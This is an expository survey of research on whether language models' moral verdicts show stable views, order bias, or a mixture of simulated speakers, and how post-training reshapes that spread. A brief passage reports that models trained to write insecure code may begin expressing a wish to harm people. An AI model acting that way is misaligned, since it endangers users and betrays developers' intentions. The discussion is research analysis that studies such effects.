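The average hardly changes, while the share of the entropy due to order ranges from almost none to all of it. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, observed the narrowing within a fixed prompt. They asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, ten times whether each text was offensive or abusive, and more of the sets of ten answers were unanimous at lower temperatures.

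### Survey answers after correction for order

An early warning about answer order came from a study of factual survey questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The study read the probabilities of the option letters and averaged them over all possible orders of the answers, or over a sample of orders when there were too many.

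Before the correction, a base model's entropy depended mainly on its size and barely on the question. For example, Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, and nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but each model's entropy was similar on both questions. After the correction, base models gave every answer roughly equal probability on every question. Post-trained models varied more between questions, but their answers were still generally closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

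After correction, a model that always picks "A" gets a perfectly even split, because each answer is listed as option A equally often, so an even split doesn't mean that the model is evenly torn. Some of the smaller models came close to always picking "A". A language model also has neither a sex nor health insurance, so it isn't surprising that it lacks settled answers to questions about them, and we can infer little from this about its verdicts on promises.

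Later studies tested newer models on opinions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. However, they ran the models at temperature 0, where a small change in probability can change the answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) sampled answers instead and still found an average shift of about 0.20 when it reversed the scale, although its model, a version of Phi-3, was small.

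*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) extended the criticism to 56 post-trained models. It used a personality questionnaire with items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to agree whatever the statement says will agree with both. On this measure, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

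These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's spread is noise. If all 56 models had the same firm personality, bias would explain nearly all the remaining differences between them. However, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale, which firm personalities would not usually produce. They asked about personality and attitudes to risk, not morality.

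### The fragility study

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured noise on moral questions directly, using 2,939 conflicts from Reddit posts dated January to March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not judge the posts, rewrote each one in 11 ways. The paper reports nearly 30,000 altered versions, although 11 per post would make about 32,000. Four models judged the versions at temperature 0.4, choosing from five verdicts, including that the narrator was at fault and that nobody was.

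Three of the changes were superficial: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail, or adding an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Two changed the point of view, retelling the story in the third person or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. The other six added a persuasive cue, such as a remark that the narrator's friends disapproved. The researchers ran each original post three times and counted a flip when the verdict on an altered version differed from the most common verdict on the original.

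| Model | Three identical verdicts on the original | Flips after superficial edits | Flips after a change of viewpoint | Flips after a persuasive cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.8% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.2% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.6% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |

The paper attributes most of the effect of superficial edits to ordinary sampling variation, because the models failed to give three identical verdicts on 4–13% of the unedited posts. This comparison understates the effect of the edits. A model that gives its usual verdict 95% of the time will fail to give three identical verdicts on 14% of posts, but a new verdict will differ from the most common of the three only about 6% of the time. The flip rates therefore need a lower baseline. GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3% exceeds even its unadjusted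 baseline of 3.9%.

The viewpoint effect is clearly larger than sampling variation, but viewpoint may not explain all of it, because the retold versions also used different answer labels, such as "Main_At_Fault" in place of the forum's abbreviations. Changing only the instructions had effects of similar size. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers normally configure an assistant, changed 22.5%.

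Removing the instructions and answer options changed 55% of the verdicts. Without them, the models gave free-form advice, and another model inferred the verdicts from it. That model agreed with each of two human raters on only about half of a validation sample, so some of these changes may be classification errors.

To find out which dilemmas were fragile, the researchers measured the entropy of verdicts across 14 repeated runs on 200 posts, and counted flips relative to a separate run. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 (0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract). Dilemmas with a wide spread were about twice as likely to flip as those with a narrow spread. The researchers conclude that the changes flip the verdict in cases that were already ambiguous.

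Some of this correlation would appear even if the changes had no effect. Two answers to the same question differ 48% of the time when verdicts split 60/40, but only 9.5% of the time when they split 95/5. Using a separate run for the comparison doesn't remove this effect. To show that a change alters verdicts in balanced cases, a researcher would have to compare the flips on each dilemma with the disagreement between repeated runs of the unchanged dilemma.

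### The distractor study

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tested whether an unrelated experience affects a model's moral verdict, as some psychologists claim smells and noise affect people's. It used 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. The researchers took them from collections that people had rated for emotional tone, and left out extreme cases such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The word "Later" then introduces the moral scenario.

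The main test used MoralChoice scenarios in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, and averaged results over both option orders. The table gives the average probability of the rule-following action with no story, a neutral story or an unpleasant one.

| Model | Clear cases: none / neutral / unpleasant | Ambiguous cases: none / neutral / unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% / 97.9% / 95.8% | 63.8% / 65.3% / 62.9% |
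| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% / 75.7% / 66.5% | 56.1% / 52.3% / 51.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% / 98.8% / 86.1% | 63.9% / 66.9% / 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% / 99.6% / 98.8% | 70.9% / 71.7% / 70.0% |

Llama's figure fell the most, by almost 30 points, but a neutral story alone lowered it by 20, so unpleasantness explains only part of the fall. On a set of 250 Reddit dilemmas, neutral text also cut Qwen's probability of blaming the narrator alone from 48.5% to 22.1%, while GPT-4.1's stayed near 6%. Images had much smaller effects than stories. The three models with large or moderate shifts somewhere in these tests are all small, so the largest shifts are a poor guide to leading assistants.

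Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason first reduced the distractor's effect on clear cases but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen's reasoning covered whether the earlier experience might have put the user in a bad mood, and how that would affect what the user was likely to do. If a model treats the distractor as information about a character, it is not simply noise, because it may change whose behaviour the model predicts.

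### No view, or a finely balanced one?

Researchers disagree about what such fragility implies. Dominguez-Olmedo et al., Khan et al. and Meyer et al. all doubt that survey answers reveal stable opinions or traits. If the order of the options decides the answer, there may be no view for the survey to measure. However, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated questionnaires yield stable differences between models, although the profiles vary with language and response format.

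We would also expect a finely balanced view to be fragile. The order bias in the opening example multiplies the odds of the first option by 4.6. On the promise question, this moves "permissible" between 90% and 30%. On a question where the model would otherwise be 99% sure, the same bias moves its answer only between 99.8% and 95.6%. If the spread reflects the model's own uncertainty, irrelevant changes should therefore flip verdicts mainly on hard questions. On knowledge tests, *Bits or permutations?* similarly reports that the rate of order-related flips tracked accuracy and output uncertainty across 41 versions of models and 12 benchmarks.

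The averages in the distractor study may understate how much verdicts shifted on ambiguous cases. Unpleasant stories lowered the average more on clear cases than on ambiguous ones in all four models, which seems to be contrary evidence. But clear cases start near 100%, so they can shift almost only downward, while on ambiguous cases rises on some scenarios may cancel falls on others. A fairer comparison would measure the size of the shift on each scenario before averaging.

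Another test is whether morally relevant changes move verdicts more than irrelevant ones. The fragility study comes closest to this. When the narrator admitted to having behaved this way before, which arguably matters morally, 12.1% of verdicts flipped, compared with 8.1% when the researchers added a detail such as the weather. The superficial edits also moved verdicts about equally in both directions, while cues that counted against the narrator increased blame. These results suggest some sensitivity to moral content, but the researchers deliberately kept the central conflict the same in every version, so they did not test a major morally relevant change.

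A researcher could add to the promise example that the friend has already released the user from it, or that the friend made the request on a Tuesday. They would need to test each version in both option orders and several wordings, with enough repeats to measure the change in the split. If the model has a finely balanced view, the release should move the verdict strongly towards "permissible" under every order and wording, while mentioning Tuesday should have little consistent effect. If there is no view, the two additions should have similar effects. A crowd of simulated speakers would also produce the first pattern, since most people would care about the release.

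## Do language models simulate many speakers when no speaker is named?

Simulating many speakers would explain a 60/40 split in a model's verdicts, but so would several other things. The way developers train base models gives a separate reason to expect such simulation. This reason is fairly strong for base models answering in ordinary prose and much weaker for assistants.

### The argument from training

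Suppose the training text contains many forum threads in which someone describes a broken promise and asks whether it was permissible. Of the people who reply, 60% say "permissible" and 40% say "wrong". For each token, the training loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that predicts 60/40 has an average loss of 0.971 bits per verdict. One that predicts 90/10 has an average loss of 1.42 bits, because it gives "wrong" a probability of only 10%. The 60/40 split gives the lowest average loss, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

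Those frequencies are an average over authors. If z stands for the author, the rules of probability give

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_z p(answer | prompt, z) p(z | prompt)

where p(answer | prompt, z) is the chance that author z gives this answer, and p(z | prompt) is the chance that z is the one writing, given the text so far. A model that matches the frequencies therefore matches this average, although the text carries no labels saying who wrote it.

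The author matters more to prediction as a reply goes on. Suppose the author has a 40% chance of condemning the act, and people who condemn it open with "A promise is a promise" ten times as often as people who excuse it. If the reply opens that way, the chance rises to 87% by Bayes' rule, and the best prediction of the verdict changes by the same amount. To predict well, a model has to infer what it can about the author from the text.

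Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes this argument and tests it on an artificial encyclopedia. Each article was a list of ten statements by one author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without labelling them by author type. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. That state also influenced what the network wrote. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that author.

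Unlike real text, this world had three distinct types of author built into it. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. It predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value changed the tone of the generated text. The network learned this from ordinary writing, although an attitude towards one product is much simpler than a person's moral views.

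Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model as a whole to hold beliefs when it is trained on people who disagree, and that beliefs belong instead to the authors it models in a given context. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), similarly distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters in the text it generates. In janus's analogy, the model is like the laws of physics and a character is like someone sitting an exam. We attribute a wrong answer to the candidate rather than to the laws of physics. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a base model itself thinks the promise may be broken.

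### What the argument leaves open

A model can match the average without representing any speaker. For a one-word verdict, it only has to predict "permissible" with 60% probability after questions like this one. When a text contains several verdicts, training favors a model that also infers what kind of speaker wrote it. For example, the two kinds of confident speaker each give the same verdict on the promise and the white lie. Any model that predicts 60/40 for the first verdict has an average loss of 0.971 bits. On the second, a model that has inferred the kind of speaker from the first has no loss, while one that predicts 60/40 again loses another 0.971 bits on average.

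Even so, the rule "the second verdict matches the first" would improve prediction just as much without mentioning an author. But linking 20 moral topics in pairs takes 190 such rules, whereas one variable for the author's outlook could cover them all. This makes it plausible that a model learns to represent speakers, though it doesn't prove it.

The argument also doesn't imply that the speakers are confident. For an author who is torn, p(answer | prompt, z) is about one half, and the formula averages that author in with the rest. A third of the authors in Andreas's encyclopedia contradicted themselves, and the network learned to imitate them too. People with no firm view may seldom reply to moral questions online, which would make the simulated speakers more confident than the public, but this is a guess.

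Andreas notes that the model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that each new token adds information about the speaker. So when the verdict is a single word, saying that "forty of the hundred speakers were sure it was wrong" is a claim about how those forty conversations would have continued.

The formula describes the best predictor of the training text, but few published exchanges resemble a survey prompt that asks a stranger to judge a promise in one word. *Simulators* points out that many different rules can fit the same training text and still give different predictions on inputs unlike it. The post also rejects the picture of a model as a set of people from whom the prompt selects one, because most prompts describe situations that never occurred in training and the prompt changes with every token the model adds.

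This helps to explain the even splits that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found when they put census questions to base models. An average over American authors would not be evenly split. Either the models were poor predictors of people, or the lettered options did not lead them to predict people's answers at all. They might instead have been predicting the text of an exam, where the correct letter is more or less random.

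### Base models and their post-trained versions

Ordinary dialogue is a fairer test. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) used it in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* to compare seven open base models with their post-trained versions. They use the same average over speakers as above, with z covering a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, and call a model that fits it a persona mixture model. Each model had to write what a person would say next in conversations from Reddit, logs of people talking to chatbots, and dialogues about booking and planning trips.

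The paper's main comparison uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 13 means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as if there were 13 equally likely options for each token. If a model has learned how people write, its perplexity should be about the same on real replies as on its own. The table gives the Reddit results for the six pairs in the paper's full tables.

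| Model | Base: human text | Base: own text | Post-trained: human text | Post-trained: own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 17.9 | 36.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 23.3 | 129.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

Most of the post-trained models predict their own text with far more certainty than text from any other source. For the base models, their own text was 22–61% more surprising than human text on Reddit, and up to two and a half times as surprising on WildChat, a set of chatbot logs. Kang and colleagues' description of the two as near parity for base models is therefore a little generous. The post-trained Llama and Mistral models were exceptions on WildChat, where their own text was also more surprising to them than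 human text.

Parity is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that gave "permissible" and "wrong" equal probability on every question would pass the test perfectly, because each verdict would have a surprisal of exactly one bit whether a person or the model wrote it. Yet its probabilities would contain no information about what people think. The low perplexities in the table rule out such crude prediction for whole sentences, but not for verdicts, which make up a tiny share of the tokens.

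Kang and colleagues also used MAUVE, which scores how closely two collections of text overlap, with 1 meaning that they are indistinguishable. On Reddit, base models scored 0.96–0.97 against human replies and post-trained models scored 0.41–0.90. The base models did much worse on the booking and planning dialogues, at 0.46–0.71. The researchers also drew eight replies to each conversation and estimated how many differed in meaning. On Reddit, the estimate was a little over six for the base models and between three and five for the post-trained models.

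Base models produce something like the variety of human replies, and post-training removes much of it. This doesn't establish that the variety comes from simulated speakers, because Kang and colleagues use a mixture of speakers to model the data and don't test it against a single speaker whose replies vary. The comparison between the two kinds of model is also slightly uneven, since the base models continued a transcript while the post-trained ones were instructed to play the user. The post-trained models' results therefore show how well an assistant impersonates someone else, and are only indirect evidence of how it answers as itself.

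For that default case, the paper makes the stronger claim that post-training leaves the personality part of z largely independent of the prompt. The paper assumes this and does not measure it. Even if the claim is true, the model could still simulate many speakers. It could ignore the prompt and draw a different personality at random each time from the same set, which would preserve the 60/40 split. To get from independence to a single personality, the paper relies on its description of developers as wanting one consistent voice.

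### The same advice for everyone

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, come closer to measuring independence from the prompt. For 1,280 situations from 14 kinds of Reddit advice thread, they compared the replies that the community had favoured with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models from late 2025. Another model sorted the replies into five approaches, including "Healer", which reassures the person while respecting their judgement, and "Stoic", which challenges them constructively.

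People used the Healer approach in 46.2% of replies, and their choice of approach varied with the kind of problem. The three models used it in 91.3–99.8% of replies. The effective number of approaches (the exponential of the entropy, which is 5 when all five are used equally often) was 3.87 for people and 1.01–1.45 for the models. It was still higher for people when a different model was the judge, though the size of the gap changed.

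The study also followed one open model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training, using a larger set of situations. The Healer share was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after training on example replies, 78.2% after training on preferences between replies, and 74.0% in the finished version. The largest change came from the example replies, before any preference training. All three judges found that reassurance increased, but only one found that overall variety fell.

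"Persona" in this study means the approach taken in a single reply. A reassuring reply can say that breaking the promise was fine, or that it was wrong but forgivable, so a model might reassure everyone and still split 60/40 on whether breaking the promise was wrong. The study does support the idea that an assistant's manner depends much less on the situation than people's does.

The model retained the other approaches. Its internal states indicated which approach suited a situation more reliably than its replies did. Further training on human replies raised the effective number of approaches from 2.33 to at least 4.08, the human level, but the resulting models gave worse advice. In a blinded comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each of these models above the ordinary assistant only about a quarter of the time. Much of the new disagreement was cynical, and much of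 the new comfort let people avoid the problem. A developer who trains on such ratings therefore has good reason to keep the model that uses fewer approaches.

### The assistant as one selected character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of the idea that post-training selects a character. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the post-trained model behaves.

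According to *The Persona Selection Model*, the base model already has a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each training example gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and less to the others. Training still leaves a distribution over Assistants rather than a single character, and both the context and the randomness of sampling affect which one appears.

A spread of verdicts could therefore survive post-training as disagreement among the characters it selects. Suppose that one in ten of a base model's characters is polite and helpful, and that post-training selects exactly those. If they divide 60/40 over the promise, as the other characters do, post-training will make the tone uniform but leave the moral disagreement unchanged.

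A few relevant training examples would quickly change a 60/40 split. Suppose each example is twice as likely to come from an Assistant that excuses the promise as from one that condemns it. Each example then doubles the odds, so three would move the split from 60/40 to 92/8. This calculation treats post-training as strict updating on evidence, which Marks and colleagues consider a somewhat stronger claim than experiments support. But it suggests why a lasting 60/40 split would be more likely on questions that training barely covered.

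Marks and colleagues base their evidence for selection partly on odd side effects of training. When researchers train a model to write insecure code, it may begin to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The proposed explanation is that the examples changed how the model represents the Assistant's character. Researchers have also found that models represent the Assistant with many of the same internal features they use for people and fictional characters. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from the base model may simply be the easiest to interpret, which would make their account look better supported than it is.

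The most direct measurement is an "assistant axis", found by Lu and colleagues. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space, and the axis is a direction in that space. According to Marks and colleagues' summary of the work, the Assistant sits at one extreme, near helpful professional humans, and the same direction already exists in the base models. Emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant's end, and researchers can also do this deliberately. Anthropic's research summary, *assistant axis*, reports that Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B then generated other identities, with names and professional experience, and that a strong enough push sometimes produced mystical prose whatever the prompt.

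Other speakers are evidently still available inside an assistant, but these experiments reach them by pushing the model or by letting it drift over a conversation. The promise question involves neither. It is the first message in a fresh conversation, when the Assistant should be most firmly in place. One could check this by recording each conversation's position on the axis just before the verdict. It would be evidence for a mixture of characters if the 40 "wrong" verdicts came from conversations further from the Assistant's end, but the axis would offer no support for a mixture if position didn't predict the verdict.

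Formatting also matters, because assistant models normally receive text marked up as a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that markup, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model might. A researcher who drops the conversation format to read token probabilities may therefore be sampling the many speakers learned in pretraining rather than the Assistant.

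### How preference training merges disagreement

Selection is only part of what happens in post-training. Developers also collect ratings, and the raters disagree with one another. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of replies and a separate model learns a score s for each reply, such that

Pr(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

If 60% of raters prefer "permissible" to "wrong", the two answers' scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. They differ by the same amount if every rater is torn and picks "permissible" 60% of the time. With one comparison from each rater, confident disagreement and shared indecision are as hard to tell apart among raters as they are among simulated speakers, and the difference can't be recovered from the scores.

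Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, such scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins against the others on average. This is because, when raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so a reply with more wins needs a higher score.

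Borda count can favor a hedged answer. Suppose 60% of raters rank "permissible" first, "it depends" second and "wrong" third, while the other 40% rank "it depends" first, "wrong" second and "permissible" third. "Permissible" wins 60% of its comparisons. "It depends" wins 70% of its comparisons, averaging 40% against "permissible" and 100% against "wrong". It therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer "permissible". An assistant trained on these scores would sound undecided even if no one involved was undecided.

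The next step usually sharpens whatever the scores favour. Developers commonly train the model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

Pr(answer after) ∝ Pr(answer before) × e^(s/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Start with a model at 60/40 and raters at 60/40. With β = 1 the model ends at about 69/31, and with β = 0.1 it ends at about 99/1. A modest majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the assistant.

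Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, so that a wide range would reveal hidden disagreement. Poddar and colleagues (2024) inferred a hidden variable for each rater from a few of that rater's choices, which keeps different outlooks separate. Both methods preserve differences among raters that preference training would otherwise average out.

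### What each stage predicts for the 60/40 split

A mixture of simulated speakers is a reasonable default explanation for the spread of verdicts when a base model continues a forum thread. It predicts that the verdict will correlate with other signs of who is writing, such as vocabulary, tone and the reasons given, and that the first few words will often be enough to predict the verdict. This prediction hardly applies when the same model chooses from a list of lettered options.

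Training a language model on example replies should make its style uniform before it makes its moral verdicts uniform. On questions the examples cover, its verdicts will follow them. On other questions, its verdicts may split roughly as they did among the base model's characters who resemble the Assistant. The model could still be simulating many speakers who disagree but write in the same style, so a uniform tone is poor evidence of a single view.

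After preference training, a model should rarely split 60/40 between two verdicts. With β = 0.1 and a model evenly split beforehand, a 51/49 division among raters would be enough to produce a 60/40 split in the model, and a 60/40 division among raters would produce a split of about 98/2. These figures are only illustrative, because real training stops short of the theoretical optimum and raters seldom compare bare verdicts. The predicted shift toward lopsided splits is consistent with the low entropies that the fragility study found on everyday conflicts.

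Those low entropies also count against the mixture view for assistants. If each new conversation drew a speaker from a population like the base model's, the assistant's answers should split on conflicts that divide people, and mostly they don't. The Assistant's preferences also seem to affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem, on heads, and a plan to poison a city's water, on tails. A simulator that kept its speakers separate should favor neither outcome, but when the model continued the user's words, it gave "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The effect held across many variants, and the base model didn't show it.

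On the mixture view, the simulated speakers could now be different versions of the Assistant, which *The Persona Selection Model* allows. The weights in a base model's mixture come from the people who wrote the training text, so its split might reflect how people divide. But once examples and ratings have reweighted the mixture, the argument from training gives no reason to expect 60% of the Assistants to represent 60% of any group of people. It is also hard to say what distinguishes several versions of one character that differ only in their verdict on this promise from a single undecided character.

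## Does the same speaker persist through one conversation?

If a model imitates a different person in each conversation, that person's other opinions should show up in the same conversation. Someone who excuses the broken promise because nobody got hurt will probably excuse a kind lie too. A researcher can test this by asking several moral questions in each of a few hundred new conversations, then comparing how often verdicts agree within a conversation with how often they agree between conversations.

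Suppose again that verdicts on the promise and the kind lie both split 60/40. The researcher gets the between-conversation figure by pairing the promise verdict from one conversation with the lie verdict from another. These match about 52% of the time by chance. If the two verdicts from the same conversation match 78% of the time, the extra 26 points correspond to a correlation of 0.54. Shuffling the pairs repeatedly shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.

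The questions must be ones on which a model's verdicts vary when it is asked repeatedly. The Reddit conflicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* would be a poor choice, because the assistants repeated the same verdict on most of them.

If the model simulates different speakers, and each speaker lasts from one question to the next, answers within a conversation should agree with each other more than answers from different conversations do, mainly on questions where people's views are correlated. If the spread instead reflects the model's own uncertainty, there should be no extra agreement if it answers each question afresh, but a lot if it adopts one moral theory per conversation.

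The contestedness account covers only how verdicts split on each question, so it doesn't predict which verdicts will occur together in a conversation. A stronger version, in which the model also copies how people's views combine, predicts the same correlations between verdicts as a survey of those people would show. Sampling noise doesn't make the verdicts in a conversation agree more. But if the researcher picks the option order once per conversation, a preference for the first option will push all the verdicts in that conversation the same way, even on unrelated questions. Picking the order separately for each question prevents this.

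### The 20-questions test

A model may appear to have made a choice before it has made one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes/no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start. The paper doesn't measure how often this occurs.

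They suggest thinking of the chatbot's character in the same way. Many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each reply rules some of them out.

But the game is a poor guide to moral views, because the secret object is arbitrary, whereas a moral view can be a disposition that the model has in every conversation. A model that condemns murder every time the user regenerates the reply need not have settled on that verdict earlier in the conversation. If its verdict on the promise changes when the user regenerates the reply, the preceding text had not fixed the verdict, but this would also be true of one undecided speaker. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the characters are represented inside the model.

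Getting the same reply each time doesn't show that the chatbot chose an object in advance either, since at temperature 0 it would name the same object every time even if it hadn't. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in text hidden from the user. With a current model that reasons before replying, a researcher would need to know whether that reasoning stays in the context when the software regenerates the answer.

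### The problem of copying

When conversations differ only in a one-word verdict on the promise, any extra agreement on the lie must come from that verdict. The model may have treated the verdict as a clue to who is speaking, or just repeated the word.

A model that copies its own earlier answers can produce exactly the same pattern of verdicts as a crowd of persistent speakers. For example, the model could draw each verdict from an urn that starts with three balls marked "permissible" and two marked "wrong", each time putting the ball back with another of the same kind. The first answer is "permissible" 60% of the time. The second is "permissible" 67% of the time after "permissible" and 50% of the time after "wrong", so the correlation between the two answers is 1/6.

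Each speaker in a crowd might have a fixed probability q of saying "permissible", drawn from a bell-like curve, the beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2. Any given sequence of answers is then as probable from this crowd as from the urn, so asking the promise question a thousand times in each conversation could not tell them apart.

### Controls for copying

Reversing the wording of a related question helps to show whether a model has a consistent outlook or is only repeating its earlier answer. The user first asks whether breaking the promise is permissible, then whether telling the kind lie is wrong. A lenient speaker would answer "yes" and then "no", while a model that repeats itself would answer "yes" twice, excusing the broken promise but condemning the lie. An unrelated question also helps, because a habit of repeating answers should affect it as much as the question about the lie,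 while a shared value should affect it less.

Another control is to insert a verdict that the model did not give. This works only if the model has written something before the verdict, such as two sentences about the situation. Otherwise, "wrong" has the same effect whether the model sampled it or the researcher typed it, because the model receives identical text either way.

To test this, a researcher can have the model write an opening and then make two copies of the conversation. In the first, the model gives its own verdict on the promise. In the second, the researcher inserts a verdict on the promise chosen by a coin flip, then asks the model about the lie. If the opening had already established a speaker who persists, the verdict on the lie should correlate, across many such conversations, with the model's own verdict in the first copy. If the model relies on the verdict it was shown,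 the verdict on the lie should correlate with the coin flip. Both effects may be present, and a regression can estimate them separately.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) comes close to this design. It presents eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm. It then presents the dilemmas again with a reminder of the model's usual earlier answer and an argument for a particular position. Because the reminder is true and comes with an argument, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a verdict, as a false reminder with no argument would.

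Researchers can also find out when the agreement arises by branching the conversation at two points. They make one pair of copies just before the verdict on the promise and another pair just after it, then ask about the lie in all four. If the earlier pair agree on the lie 54% of the time and the later pair 75%, the verdict on the promise produced most of the agreement. If both pairs agree 75% of the time, the agreement came from the opening text.

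Even with all these controls, the answers could still come from one undecided assistant that applies the same principle to both questions. Answers about the speaker's life would be better evidence.

### The martingale test

All these comparisons are easier to interpret if the answers in a conversation could have come from one fixed speaker. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give a way to check. They test for the martingale property, which requires that for every k

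Pr(answer n + k is a | first n answers) = Pr(answer n + 1 is a | first n answers)

The model's forecast for a distant answer, averaged over the answers it might give in between, should equal its forecast for the next answer. If the user keeps asking about the promise, then across many such conversations the tenth answer should be "permissible" as often as the first.

The property also implies that an answer should predict a distant answer as well as it predicts the next one. This helps detect a model that tends to repeat only its latest answer, since its correlation might fall from 0.5 between neighbouring answers to 0.25 at a distance of two and 0.125 at a distance of three. A speaker with a fixed q gives the same correlation at every distance, but so does the urn, so the test cannot detect a model that copies from its whole history.

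Falck and colleagues tested six older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the simplest task, the prompt contained 50 flips of a biased coin, and the model generated more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures from that range were more common over 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

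Falck and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn from their context in a Bayesian way. They expected some failures over long sequences, because small errors accumulate. A 1% chance of going wrong at each answer becomes a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 answers, and a 63% chance in 100. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's predictions can still stay close to it. That might be enough for a moral experiment with five or ten answers per conversation.

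Later work used ordinary questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B for a long series of answers to the same multiple-choice question. In their example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the series with five answers the model gave separately greatly reduced the drift.

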